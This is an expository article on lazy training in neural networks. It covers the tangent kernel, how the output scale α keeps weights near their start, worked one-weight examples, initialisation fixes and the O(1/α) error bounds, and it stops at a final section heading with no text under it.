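# Lazy training: when a neural network follows its linear approximation, and how the error shrinks with the output scale

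## What is being compared when a network is called lazy?

Lazy training is a regime in which a neural network behaves throughout training almost exactly like a much simpler model, its first-order approximation around its starting weights. The weights are the network's adjustable numbers, and training changes them gradually until the outputs on a set of examples come close to the desired ones. The network's outputs depend on the weights non-linearly, which makes training hard to analyse. The approximation's outputs depend on them linearly, and for a linear model one can often write down the whole course of training in advance. Much of what theorists can prove about the training of very large networks relies on replacing the network with this approximation, but researchers disagree about how well it describes the networks people actually build.

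The idea goes back to June 2018, when Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced a function that measures, for any pair of inputs, how strongly training on one changes the network's output on the other. They proved that for certain networks this function, the neural tangent kernel, stays fixed during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. Around the same time, several groups proved that very large networks reach zero training error while their weights hardly move. That December, Chizat and Bach (2018), in *A Note on Lazy Training in Supervised Differentiable Programming*, attributed this effect to a choice of scale, often implicit in how a network is initialised, rather than to the number of weights, as one might expect. They argued that essentially any model with adjustable parameters can train lazily if its initial outputs are close enough to zero.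 In 2019 they expanded the note with Edouard Oyallon into *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*.

The term "lazy" is still in use. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) contrasts lazy learning with "rich" learning, in which the network's internal representations change. It lists this contrast, along with infinite width and infinite depth, among the simplifying limits on which a theory of deep learning can build.

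### The model and its linearisation

Suppose a network returns one number for each of N training examples. Let w be the vector of all its weights. The model h maps w to h(w), the list of the network's N outputs. The training inputs are fixed, so h depends only on w. A loss function R turns a list of outputs y into a single number that measures how far off they are. The standard example is the square loss, R(y) = ½‖y − y*‖², where y* is the list of target values.

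Gradient descent moves the weights a short step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, recomputes the direction, and repeats. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely short steps. The weights then follow a smooth curve w(t) that satisfies w'(t) = −∇F(w(t)), where F is the loss as a function of the weights.

The derivative Dh(w) is a matrix with one row per example and one column per weight, and each entry is the rate at which that output changes when that weight changes. Write w0 for the initial weights. The first-order Taylor expansion of the model around w0 is

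h̄(w) = h(w0) + Dh(w0)(w − w0).

The linearised model h(w0) + Dh(w0)(w − w0) differs from h(w) by at most ½ · Lip(Dh) · ‖w − w0‖², where Lip(Dh), the Lipschitz constant of the derivative, measures how strongly the model curves in its weights.

The linearised model is linear in the weights, but it need not be linear in the input. Take a network with a single neuron, b·tanh(ax), with input x and weights a and b. At the starting weights a0 and b0, its derivative with respect to b is tanh(a0x), and its derivative with respect to a is b0·x·(1 − tanh²(a0x)). Both are curved functions of x. The linearised model adds them to the initial function with coefficients b − b0 and a − a0. Training can change these coefficients but not the shapes of the two curves. People usually describe these shapes as frozen features, as does *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026), a paper on diffusion models. *Wide Neural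 Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) gives deep linear networks as the opposite case. They stack several layers with no non-linearity in between, so they are linear in the input and non-linear in the weights.

### Two objectives with the same output scale

Now multiply the output by a positive number α, the output scale, so that αh(w) is what has to match the targets. The network and its linearisation each get their own objective:

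F_α(w) = R(αh(w)) / α²

F̄_α(w) = R(αh̄(w)) / α²

The comparison involves two separate training runs, both starting at w0. The network follows the gradient flow of F_α along a path w(t), and the linearised model follows the gradient flow of F̄_α along its own path w̄(t). This is a harder comparison than evaluating the Taylor expansion at the weights the network has reached, because the linearised model's weights come from its own training.

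Dividing the loss by α² keeps the speed of training comparable across values of α. A larger α increases the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights by a factor α, and also makes the output change α times as much for a given change in the weights. Without the division, the outputs at α = 1,000 would move a million times faster than at α = 1, and comparing the two runs at time t = 1 would be meaningless. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019) varied α over eleven orders of magnitude in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, and give this as their reason for the prefactor. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) gets the same effect by dividing the learning rate by α², since otherwise the learning rate is too large for networks with a large α, and those with a small α take too long to train.

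Dividing the loss by a constant does not move its minimum. For the square loss, it also gives F_α(w) = ½‖h(w) − y*/α‖², so training αh towards y* is the same problem as training h towards the smaller target y*/α. If α is large and the model's initial outputs are near zero, h needs to change only a little to reach this target, which is roughly why a large α makes training lazy.

### How the outputs move

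Write y(t) = αh(w(t)) for the network's scaled outputs during training and ȳ(t) = αh̄(w̄(t)) for those of the linearised model. The chain rule gives the gradient of F_α, and hence the motion of the weights:

w'(t) = −(1/α) · Dh(w(t))ᵀ ∇R(y(t)).

A second use of the chain rule gives the motion of the outputs, y'(t) = α · Dh(w(t)) · w'(t). Substituting one into the other, the factors of α cancel. The same steps for the linearised model, whose derivative is Dh(w0) at all times, give its counterpart:

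y'(t) = −Σ(w(t)) ∇R(y(t))

ȳ'(t) = −Σ(w0) ∇R(ȳ(t))

where Σ(w) = Dh(w)Dh(w)ᵀ is the tangent kernel, an N × N matrix. The same object goes by the name neural tangent kernel, or NTK. Both output paths start from αh(w0), and the equations differ only in the kernel: the network's moves with its weights, and the linearised model's stays at its initial value. The output scale no longer appears in either equation. It can still matter through the starting value αh(w0) and through how far the weights travel, and therefore how much Σ(w(t)) has changed by the time training stops.

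The entry of Σ(w) for examples i and j is the inner product of the gradients of outputs i and j with respect to the weights. It measures how strongly an error on example j changes the output for example i during training. *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (Chaudhari and Moura, 2026) studies a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which pass on their input when it is positive and output zero otherwise. Only the biases, the constants added to each neuron's input, are trained. The kernel entry for two inputs is then a fixed constant times the number of neurons active on both. If two inputs activate the same neurons, their outputs receive identical updates, however far apart the inputs are.

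Solving the network's equation requires tracking every weight, because Σ(w(t)) depends on all of them. The linearised equation involves only the N outputs and one fixed matrix. The approximation error is the distance ‖y(t) − ȳ(t)‖ between the two solutions.

### Solving the linearised equation

Under the square loss the gradient ∇R(ȳ) is just ȳ − y*, so the gap to the target obeys a linear differential equation with a constant matrix. Its solution is a matrix exponential:

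ȳ(t) = y* + exp(−tΣ(w0)) (αh(w0) − y*).

The kernel is symmetric, so we can split the gap into components along its eigenvectors. The component with eigenvalue λ shrinks by the factor exp(−λt), independently of the others. Directions with large eigenvalues are fitted first, and a direction with eigenvalue zero is never fitted. The smallest eigenvalue is σ_min², where σ_min is the smallest singular value of Dh(w0)ᵀ. When it is positive, the linearised model can fit any targets on the training data, and the slowest component of the gap shrinks at rate σ_min².

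The gap can close much faster along some directions than others. Jacot and colleagues used a network 10,000 neurons wide and a batch of 512 handwritten digits from MNIST, and found that the three largest eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. By the formula, the gap halves every 15 units of time along the leading direction, which is nearly a constant function, about every 640 units along the second, and nearly every 900 along the third. They took this as an argument for stopping training early, since the slow directions tend to be noisier.

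The weights have a closed form too. If Σ(w0) is invertible,

w̄(t) = w0 + (1/α) · Dh(w0)ᵀ Σ(w0)⁻¹ (I − exp(−tΣ(w0))) (y* − αh(w0)),

and inserting this into the first-order expansion at a new input gives the prediction there. So, as Lee and colleagues note, nobody has to run gradient descent to know what the linearised model will do. The initial kernel and the initial outputs are enough. For losses other than the square loss the kernel is still fixed, but the differential equation is in general no longer linear and this formula does not apply.

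Jacot and colleagues also tested the formula's predictions on real networks. They gave networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 a target that differed from the initial function along only the second eigenvector. The formula predicts that the outputs will then move to the target in a straight line. Wider networks strayed less from the line, though there were only two trials per width. The narrower networks also converged faster, probably because their kernel grew during training. Multiplying the kernel by some factor has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by that factor.

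### Three meanings of "lazy"

Researchers use "lazy" for at least three properties: the weights move little, the tangent kernel stays constant, and the output paths of the network and its linearisation stay close. The 2018 note introduced lazy training as training that ends near its starting weights. The 2019 paper describes it as a non-linear model behaving like a linear one. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) combines several properties in one description, with weights that barely move, a kernel that does not vary in time and representations that are essentially frozen. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the lazy regime as following the linearised model when surveying earlier work, but its formal definition requires only that no neuron's weight vector end up further than 1/√n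 from its start, in a network of width n.

In wide networks under the usual assumptions, the three properties tend to occur together, so loose usage does little harm there. Models with a single weight and a single training example are enough to show that the properties differ. Suppose the weight starts at 0 and the target and α are both 1. The first model, h(w) = 0.01w, is already linear. The second is h(w) = (exp(cw) − 1)/c, where the constant c sets how strongly the model curves. Its linearisation is h̄(w) = w for every c, and its kernel is exp(2cw).

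| Model | Distance the weight travels | Final kernel ÷ initial kernel | Largest gap between the output paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| h(w) = 0.01w | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| exponential, c = 0.01 | 0.995 | 1.02 | 0.003 |
| exponential, c = 100 | 0.046 | 10,201 | 0.99 |

The linear model's weight moves much further than the others, yet its kernel is exactly constant and its approximation error is exactly zero, because a linear model is its own linearisation. Defining laziness by small weight movement would therefore classify this run as non-lazy. The strongly curved exponential's weight moves less than a twentieth of a unit, but its kernel grows ten-thousandfold, and it gets halfway to the target after about 0.01 units of time, while its linearisation takes 0.69. Whether a run is lazy therefore depends on how much the model curves along the way as well as how far the weight moves.

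*On the linearity of large non-linear models* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) shows that, in actual networks, whether the weights move only a little depends on how the movement is measured. In a network with one wide hidden layer of n neurons, each weight moves by an amount of order 1/√n, which vanishes as the network grows. But there are n such weights, and the Euclidean length of the whole movement cannot shrink if the output has to change by a fixed amount and its gradient is bounded. The error of the Taylor expansion depends on this length, so tiny changes in individual weights do not explain why the kernel stays nearly constant. In the networks the paper analyses, the kernel stays nearly constant because the second derivative of the model shrinks with width. The paper also shows that if a non-linear function is applied to a wide network's final output, the kernel can change substantially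 even though each weight barely moves. Gradient descent can still fit the training data in such cases, so successful training does not require a constant kernel.

If Σ(w(t)) equals Σ(w0) throughout the run, the network and its linear approximation follow the same output equation from the same starting point, so their outputs on the training data agree exactly. Being constant at every possible w is a much stronger condition. Liu and colleagues prove that it holds if and only if the model is linear in its weights, so for a network that is non-linear in its weights, "constant" can only mean nearly constant, or constant in the region that training visits. Matching paths do not require a constant kernel. The kernel is multiplied in the output equation by ∇R(y), the gradient of the loss, which is zero once the examples are fitted, so later changes in the kernel do not separate the paths.

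A ReLU network in which only the biases are trained is a less artificial example of the constant-kernel case. Chaudhari and Moura prove that the kernel stays exactly fixed as long as no neuron switches on or off for any training example. During that time, training is ordinary least squares, however far the biases move.

Of the three properties, matching paths is the one that makes the closed-form solution describe the network, so it is the best meaning for "lazy". The match has to hold along the whole path. All three models in the table end at the target, as do their linearisations, so comparing only the final training outputs would show perfect agreement even in the case where the two runs had almost nothing in common.

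### Agreement at the start comes free

Every smooth model follows its linearisation for a while. At t = 0 the two output equations have the same right-hand side, so the outputs start with the same value and velocity. After a short time t, the weights, and therefore the kernel, have changed by an amount proportional to t, so the gap between the outputs is of order t². Even the exponential model with c = 100 follows its linearisation at first. The two diverge noticeably once the output reaches about 0.01, by which point the kernel has already quadrupled. Geiger and colleagues saw the same initial agreement in deep networks that were plainly learning features. Training was linear up to a time that grew in proportion to α√n, and the kernel changed significantly only after that.

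Early agreement between a network and its linearisation is weak evidence of laziness. Agreement that lasts until training stops is unusual, so whether a run counts as lazy depends on when it stops. *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025) analyses a simple model in which products of weights replace the coefficients of a linear regression. When the initial weights are large, the model follows its linearisation at first. If it has more weights than it needs, it fits the training data completely in this phase but predicts poorly on new data. Much later, at a time that grows with the logarithm of the initial scale, it leaves the linear path and moves to a sparse solution that predicts well. The same run is therefore lazy if it stops after the first phase, but not if it continues through the second.

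Whether a network is lazy also depends on the training algorithm. Zhang and colleagues call a network lazy if its neurons stay in a small neighbourhood of their starting weights. They prove that if random noise is added to the targets at every step, all the neurons of a two-layer linear network eventually leave that neighbourhood. The noise keeps the loss gradient from vanishing, so the weights keep moving after they would otherwise have stopped.

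A claim of laziness needs a stopping time T and a bound on the largest value of ‖y(t) − ȳ(t)‖ over all t up to T. Increasing the output scale α is the most direct way to shrink that value, and increasing the width also shrinks it under the right scaling.

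## Why does a larger output scale keep the weights near their start?

Training αh towards y* is equivalent to training h towards y*/α, so if the model's initial output is zero, h needs to change only a little when α is large. Near the starting weights, h changes by roughly Dh(w0)(w − w0), and Dh(w0) does not depend on α, so with α = 1,000 a weight change a thousand times smaller is enough. By this argument, as Geiger and colleagues put it, the distance the weights move falls as 1/α.

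The linear approximation is more accurate over short distances because the error from curvature grows with the square of the distance. If the weights travel a distance of order 1/α, the linearised model's error in h is of order 1/α². Multiplying the output by α also multiplies this error by α, so the error in αh is of order 1/α. Doubling α therefore halves the distance, quarters the error in h and halves the error in αh.

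### One gradient step

In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach turn this intuition into a number that one can compute before training starts. They look at a single gradient step of small size η, from w0 to w1 = w0 − η∇F(w0), where F(w) = R(h(w)) and α has not yet entered. The step lowers the loss by about η‖∇F(w0)‖². Relative to its starting value, the loss changes by

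Δ(F) ≈ η · ‖∇F(w0)‖² / F(w0).

The same step moves the weights a distance η‖∇F(w0)‖. Over that distance the derivative Dh changes by at most about the distance times ‖D²h(w0)‖, the size of the second derivative, which measures the model's strongest curvature in any direction. Relative to its starting size, the derivative changes by at most

Δ(Dh) ≤ η · ‖∇F(w0)‖ · ‖D²h(w0)‖ / ‖Dh(w0)‖.

Training is lazy when the loss falls substantially before the derivative has changed much, so Δ(F) has to be much larger than Δ(Dh). The step size and one factor of the gradient cancel, which leaves the condition

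‖∇F(w0)‖ / F(w0) ≫ ‖D²h(w0)‖ / ‖Dh(w0)‖.

For the square loss, F(w0) is ½‖h(w0) − y*‖², and the gradient Dh(w0)ᵀ(h(w0) − y*) has a length of roughly ‖Dh(w0)‖ · ‖h(w0) − y*‖. Inserting both and dropping a factor of 2 turns the condition into κ_h(w0) ≪ 1, where

κ_h(w0) = ‖h(w0) − y*‖ · ‖D²h(w0)‖ / ‖Dh(w0)‖².

Chizat and colleagues call this quantity the inverse relative scale of the model. The linearised model must move its weights by at least ‖h(w0) − y*‖ / ‖Dh(w0)‖ to reach the target. The weights can move by about ‖Dh(w0)‖ / ‖D²h(w0)‖ before the derivative has changed by as much as its own size. κ_h is the first distance divided by the second, so a small value means that the model reaches the target long before its curvature matters. For the exponential models of the previous section, κ_h equals c, which was 0.01 in the lazy run and 100 in the other.

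κ_h is only an estimate, and it can err in both directions. The formula for the length of the gradient is exact only if the initial error points in the direction to which the outputs respond most strongly. On the batch of handwritten digits that Jacot and colleagues examined, the largest eigenvalue of the kernel was about 42 times the second largest. An error along the second eigenvector would give a gradient about 6.5 times shorter than the formula assumes (the square root of 42), and Dh would change about 6.5 times more for the same relative fall in the loss. A run that has to remove such an error completely needs a smaller κ_h to stay lazy until the end.

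Chizat and colleagues point out that training can be lazy even when κ_h is large. For example, suppose the model h(u, v) = u − 100v² starts with both weights at zero and has target 1. Its second derivative has size 200, so κ_h = 200. But the gradient with respect to v is zero whenever v is zero, so v never moves and the model equals its linearisation throughout training. κ_h is large because ‖D²h‖ measures the strongest curvature in any direction, including those in which the weights never move.

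Scaling the output by α multiplies both Dh and D²h by α. Since D²h stands in the numerator of κ_h and the square of Dh in the denominator, one factor of α survives below the line:

κ_αh(w0) = (1/α) · ‖αh(w0) − y*‖ · ‖D²h(w0)‖ / ‖Dh(w0)‖².

If h(w0) = 0, the remaining factors do not depend on α, so κ_αh(w0) = κ_h(w0)/α. A large enough α can then make any smooth model lazy, however strongly it curves, if its gradient at the start is not zero.

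### Larger initial weights

Few people put an explicit α in front of a network, but many change the size of its initial weights, and in a large class of models this comes to the same thing. A model is homogeneous of degree q if multiplying all its weights by a positive factor s multiplies its output by s^q. A ReLU network with q layers and no biases has this property, because each layer passes the factor on and adds one of its own. Each differentiation lowers the power by one, so Dh grows as s^(q−1) and D²h as s^(q−2), and

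κ_h(s·w0) = (1/s^q) · ‖s^q h(w0) − y*‖ · ‖D²h(w0)‖ / ‖Dh(w0)‖².

This is the formula for κ_αh with s^q in place of α, so doubling every initial weight of a five-layer network has the same effect as setting α = 32.

The equivalence holds for the whole training run. Suppose training starts from s·w0 with the ordinary loss R(h(w)), and write the weights as w = s·v. Then v starts at w0 and, by the chain rule, follows the same path as gradient flow on F_α with α = s^q, but s^(2(q−1)) times faster. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, note that the initial tangent kernel grows by the same factor, which explains the extra speed.

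Chizat and colleagues illustrated the effect with a two-layer ReLU network of 20 neurons, trained on 15 points in the plane with targets generated by a smaller network of three neurons. When the initial weights were small, the 20 neurons turned until they lined up with the three. When the initial weights were large, the network also reached almost zero training loss, but its neurons hardly moved. Theorists still classify training by the size of the initial weights. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) equates large initial weights with the lazy regime and describes the small-weight regime as much less well understood.

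Woodworth and colleagues solved one homogeneous model for every size of initial weights. The model is a linear function of d inputs in which the coefficient of input i is a difference of two squared weights, so q = 2. All the weights start at the same value s, which makes every coefficient zero at the start. With fewer training examples than inputs, many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly, and which one training finds depends on s. When s is large, training finds the set with the smallest Euclidean norm, as it does for the linearised model, but when s is small it finds the set with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to have few non-zero entries.

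Their bounds show that the lazy end is far easier to reach. If the smallest possible norm is 1, s = 6.8 guarantees a squared norm within 10% of the minimum. At the other end, with 100 inputs and a smallest possible sum of 1, the bound requires s below e^(−1000) to guarantee the same accuracy. They suggest this is why experimenters had found the behaviour at that end hard to demonstrate.

### One weight, worked through

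Take h(w) = w + w²/2 with a single weight that starts at 0, a single training example with target 1, and the square loss. Here h(0) = 0, Dh(w) = 1 + w and D²h = 1, so κ_h = 1 and κ_αh = 1/α. The tangent kernel is (1 + w)² = 1 + 2w + w², which equals 1 + 2h(w). In terms of the scaled output y = αh(w), this is 1 + 2y/α, and the output equation becomes

y' = (1 + 2y/α)(1 − y), with y(0) = 0.

The linearised model h̄(w) = w has a kernel of 1 throughout, so its output obeys ȳ' = 1 − ȳ. Both equations have explicit solutions. With c = 2/α,

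y(t) = (e^((1+c)t) − 1) / (e^((1+c)t) + c)

ȳ(t) = 1 − e^(−t).

The network's output is always ahead of the linearised model's, because the network's kernel grows as its output rises. The network's weight stops at w = √(1 + 2/α) − 1, where w + w²/2 = 1/α, and the linearised model's weight stops at 1/α.

| α | Distance the weight travels | Final kernel ÷ initial kernel | Largest gap between the output paths | Gap between the final weights |
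|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.732 | 3 | 0.232 | 0.268 |
| 10 | 0.0954 | 1.2 | 0.031 | 0.0046 |
| 100 | 0.00995 | 1.02 | 0.0032 | 0.00005 |

At α = 1, the kernel triples during training, and the outputs of the network and its linear approximation differ at one point by almost a quarter of the distance to the target. At α = 100, the kernel grows by 2%, and the two output paths would look identical on a plot. Each tenfold increase in α shrinks the gap between the outputs about tenfold and the gap between the weights about a hundredfold.

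For large α, the gap between the outputs satisfies, to first order in c, a linear equation with solution c · e^(−t) · (t − 1 + e^(−t)). This peaks at t ≈ 1.59 with a height of 0.162c, or 0.324/α. The gap between the final weights approaches 1/(2α²). The linearised model's weights move slightly further than the network's because the network's upward curvature produces part of its output. Chizat and colleagues prove that both rates, 1/α for outputs and 1/α² for weights, hold as upper bounds for any smooth model with zero initial output over a fixed training time.

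### When the initial output is not zero

Everything so far relied on h(w0) being close to zero. Adding a constant to the example gives h(w) = 0.6 + w + w²/2. The derivative, the curvature and the kernel at the start are the same as before. The lowest value h can take is 0.1, at w = −1, so the scaled output can never fall below 0.1α. For any α above 10, this is more than the target of 1, and the network cannot fit its single training example. Its linearisation, 0.6 + w, has no lowest value and fits the example for every α.

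With α = 100, the output starts at 60. Gradient flow pushes the weight down towards −1, where the derivative is zero, so the output settles at 10 while the linearised model's output converges to 1. With α = 1,000, the network's output settles at 100 and the linearised model's again converges to 1. Increasing α here makes the approximation worse in absolute terms and does not improve it relative to the initial error.

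In the formula for κ_αh, the initial error ‖αh(w0) − y*‖ now grows with α and cancels the factor 1/α in front, so κ_αh approaches ‖h(w0)‖ · ‖D²h(w0)‖ / ‖Dh(w0)‖², which is 0.6 in the example. The target for h is y*/α, which is close to zero when α is large, so a model that starts at 0.6 has to bring h almost to zero, however large α is.

Geiger and colleagues saw this problem in deep networks trained on images of clothing. When they trained αh(w) directly, training did not converge for α much larger than 1, and the test error at large α was far worse than with the initial output removed. Removing it made no difference at small α, because the outputs grow so much during training that their initial values are negligible. *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* (2025) imposes a similar condition on very deep residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input. It assumes for the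 limit α → ∞ that these corrections and their derivatives with respect to the input are zero when averaged over the random initial weights. Without this assumption, the signal passing through the network could explode.

Shrinking the initial weights of a homogeneous model makes its initial output small, but it also moves training away from the lazy regime. In a three-layer network, multiplying the weights by s = 0.1 divides the output by 1,000, which has the same effect as setting α = 0.001. The gradient shrinks too, and a network with two or more layers does not train at all if its weights start at exactly zero. A useful remedy has to remove the initial output without changing the derivative.

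### Two ways to start from zero

For a network with one hidden layer, Chizat and colleagues draw half of the neurons at random, then give each one a partner with the same input weights and the opposite output weight. The partners' outputs cancel on every input, including inputs outside the training set. Their derivatives do not cancel, because training can move the partners apart. The paired model is h(w_a) − h(w_b), with both sets of weights starting at w0. Its derivative consists of two blocks, Dh(w0) and −Dh(w0). The minus sign disappears on squaring, so the kernel is 2Σ(w0), and dividing the output by √2 brings it back to Σ(w0).

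Hu, Li and Yu (2019) show in *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data* that, for any architecture, duplicating the whole network makes the initial output zero without distorting the kernel. Chizat and Bach had proposed in 2018 to duplicate only the last hidden layer. In a deep network, this makes the initial output zero whatever the earlier layers compute, so the loss has no gradient with respect to their weights. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019) calculated in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks* that this distorts the kernel by doubling the last two layers' share and eliminating the share of all earlier layers.

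For smooth models, pairing whole networks also makes the kernel change more slowly. The two copies start moving in opposite directions, so the changes of order 1/α in their kernels cancel, leaving only changes of order 1/α². Pairing the example h(w) = w + w²/2 with a copy of itself reduces the largest gap between the output paths at α = 10 from 0.031 to about 0.001.

The other remedy is to train h(w) − h(w0) instead of h(w). Subtracting a constant does not change Dh or D²h at any w, so the tangent kernel and the curvature stay the same and only the initial error changes. Subtracting 0.6 from the failing example gives back w + w²/2, and therefore the whole table above. Chizat and colleagues used this method for a standard image classifier, and Geiger and colleagues used it throughout their experiments. It works for any architecture without doubling the number of trained weights, but the user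 has to keep the initial weights and evaluate the initial network on every new input.

### What a non-zero start does to predictions

A very wide network with ordinary random weights starts with outputs of moderate size and no large α to magnify them, and it can train lazily all the same. The initial output then affects what the network predicts on new inputs. Zhang, Xu and colleagues proved an exact formula for a linearised model that fits its training data completely. Its final prediction at an input x is

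f₀(x) + h_init(x) − g(x).

Here f₀ is what the same model would have learned starting from zero output, h_init is the initial output, and g is what the model would learn starting from zero output if the targets were the initial outputs. On the training inputs h_init and g agree, so the last two terms cancel. On other inputs their difference, which comes from the random initialization, stays in the prediction. If the random initial functions average to zero, this difference can only add to the expected squared error.

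In experiments on house prices, with 400 training examples and a network 100,000 neurons wide, pairing gave a much smaller test error and faster training than the ordinary start. Hu and colleagues trained a network of 10,000 neurons to distinguish handwritten fives from eights, and varied the size of the initial output while holding the kernel fixed. Smaller initial outputs gave lower test error. They compare the initial output to noise in the labels, because it depends on the input but is unrelated to the right answer.

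Chen, Li and Lin (2024), in *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel*, derived how this noise affects the error as the training set grows. They proved that a wide enough ReLU network with the ordinary random start stays close to its kernel approximation at every input and at all times, even though its initial output is not zero. But its squared error on new data falls no faster than N^(−3/(d+3)), where N is the size of the training set and d is the dimension of the input, however smooth the true function is. With ten input dimensions, halving the error takes about 20 times as much data. Starting with zero output avoids this limit. Real networks usually start with non-zero outputs and do well on inputs with far more than ten dimensions. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the kernel approximation may not fully explain their performance.

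## How fast does the error shrink over a fixed training time?

Chizat and colleagues prove the rates from the one-weight example for any smooth model, provided one fixes the training time T before increasing α. They need three assumptions:

- The initial output is zero, h(w0) = 0.
- The derivative Dh is locally Lipschitz. Around any point there is a ball in which Dh changes by at most a constant times the distance between the weights.
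- The loss R is non-negative and its gradient is Lipschitz with some constant M, so that ‖∇R(y) − ∇R(z)‖ ≤ M‖y − z‖ for any two outputs y and z.

The square loss satisfies the last condition with M = 1, and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, also satisfies it. The loss does not have to be convex. Then, for all times t up to T,

‖w(t) − w0‖ = O(1/α)

‖w(t) − w̄(t)‖ = O(1/α²)

‖αh(w(t)) − αh̄(w̄(t))‖ = O(1/α),

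where O(1/α) means at most a constant times 1/α once α is large. The constants depend on the model, the loss and T, but not on α. The proof bounds the movement of the weights, then the change in the kernel, then the gap between the outputs, and finally the gap between the weights.

### How far the weights can travel

Under gradient flow the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared speed of the weights:

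d/dt F_α(w(t)) = −‖∇F_α(w(t))‖² = −‖w'(t)‖².

The loss cannot fall below zero, so the squared speed, integrated from 0 to T, is at most the initial value F_α(w0) = R0/α², where R0 = R(αh(w0)). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into a bound on distance, because the square of the path's length is at most T times the integrated squared speed:

‖w(t) − w0‖ ≤ √(T·R0)/α for all t ≤ T.

*Tight conditions for when the NTK approximation is valid* (Boix-Adserà and Littwin, 2023) singles out this energy bound, which is implicit in the original proof. The bound assumes only that gradient flow on the model exists, and it also applies to the linearised model. In the one-weight example with α = 100 and T = 1.6, it limits the distance the weight can move to 0.0089, and the weight actually moves 0.0080.

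Because the initial output is assumed to be zero, R0 equals R(0), which does not depend on α. With a nonzero initial output, R0 grows like α² under the square loss and the bound stops shrinking, as with the model that started at 0.6.

### From the weights to the outputs

Take a ball of radius r around w0 on which the model and its derivative have finite Lipschitz constants Lip(h) and Lip(Dh). Once α is at least √(T·R0)/r, the weights stay inside it until time T. Since Dh enters the kernel twice, moving the weights changes the kernel by at most

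‖Σ(w(t)) − Σ(w0)‖ ≤ 2 · Lip(h) · Lip(Dh) · ‖w(t) − w0‖,

which is O(1/α).

Now compare the output paths y(t) and ȳ(t). Subtracting one output equation from the other gives

y' − ȳ' = −(Σ(w(t)) − Σ(w0)) ∇R(y) − Σ(w0) (∇R(y) − ∇R(ȳ)).

The two paths therefore separate because the kernel has changed and because, once they are apart, the gradients of the loss differ between them even where the kernel has not changed.

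The kernel's contribution is small. The loss never rises above R0 during training, and a non-negative function whose gradient has Lipschitz constant M satisfies ‖∇R(y)‖ ≤ √(2M·R(y)). The gradient is therefore bounded by √(2M·R0), and the changed kernel adds at most C1/α to the speed at which the paths separate, with C1 = 2 · Lip(h) · Lip(Dh) · R0 · √(2MT). The difference in gradients adds at most C2 times the current gap, with C2 = M‖Dh(w0)‖². Writing Δ(t) for the gap ‖y(t) − ȳ(t)‖,

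Δ'(t) ≤ C1/α + C2·Δ(t), with Δ(0) = 0.

The gap appears on both sides, since a gap that already exists can feed its own growth. Thomas Hakon Grönwall proved in 1919 the inequality that deals with this situation: Δ can never overtake the solution of the corresponding equation, with = in place of ≤. To see why, multiply Δ by exp(−C2·t). The derivative of the product is at most (C1/α) · exp(−C2·t), and integrating gives

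Δ(t) ≤ (C1/(α·C2)) · (exp(C2·t) − 1).

For a fixed T, the right-hand side is a constant divided by α.

The velocities of the weights differ by

w' − w̄' = −(1/α) · [(Dh(w) − Dh(w0))ᵀ ∇R(y) + Dh(w0)ᵀ (∇R(y) − ∇R(ȳ))].

Both terms in the bracket are O(1/α), and the factor in front makes the difference O(1/α²). Integrating up to time T multiplies this bound by at most T.

The network and its linearisation make similar predictions on inputs outside the training set when α is large, because their weights differ by only O(1/α²). Their scaled predictions at a new input x differ because the two runs have different weights and because the network curves away from its Taylor expansion. The output scale multiplies the effect of the weight difference by α, so that effect is O(1/α). The curvature also contributes O(1/α), as it does on the training inputs, so the predictions at x differ by O(1/α) in total.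 If the weight gap were only O(1/α), multiplying by α would leave an O(1) bound, and the proof would not guarantee that the predictions on new inputs agree as α grows.

### Where the factor exponential in time comes from

The bound on Δ contains exp(C2·T), and C2·T is not small in practice. Gradient descent needs a step size of at most about 1/(M·Lip(h)²) to remain stable. At that step size, if ‖Dh(w0)‖ is close to Lip(h), C2·T is roughly the number of steps. After 100 steps the factor is e^100, about 10^43, which is too large for any practical α to offset.

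The exponential enters through the term C2·Δ, which assumes the worst about the loss: that its gradient pushes the two paths apart as hard as its Lipschitz constant allows. Without convexity this can really happen. Consider a model with two weights u and v and two outputs,

h(u, v) = (u, v + u²/2),

with both weights starting at zero and with the loss ½(y1 − 1)² + 1 + cos y2. The first output has an ordinary target of 1. The second starts exactly on a crest of the cosine, where the slope is zero. In the linearised model the outputs are αu and αv, nothing ever pushes v, and the second output stays at 0 forever. In the network, moving u to fit the first output also shifts the second by αu²/2, which is at most about 1/(2α). That is enough to knock it off the crest, and from then on its distance from the crest grows in proportion to e^t. For large α, the gap between the second outputs is approximately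 e^t/(6α) until it becomes large, and it ends close to π, the bottom of the cosine.

The gap reaches 1 at about t = 8.8 with α = 1,000 and at about t = 15.7 with α = 1,000,000, so a thousandfold increase in α less than doubles the time for which the approximation holds. Keeping the gap below 1 until t = 30 would take an α of more than a trillion. So for smooth non-convex losses in general, the exponential dependence on training time cannot be an artefact of Grönwall's inequality, though the example only works if training starts on the crest or within roughly 1/α of it.

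Boix-Adserà and Littwin ask whether an α that grows only polynomially with T is enough for losses other than the square loss, without conditions on how evenly the model's outputs respond to training. The cosine example shows that it is not enough for every smooth loss, but does not settle the question for convex losses. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) has since given a bound for convex losses that does not grow with time, but it applies to wide networks trained with a penalty on the weights.

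### The square loss removes the exponential

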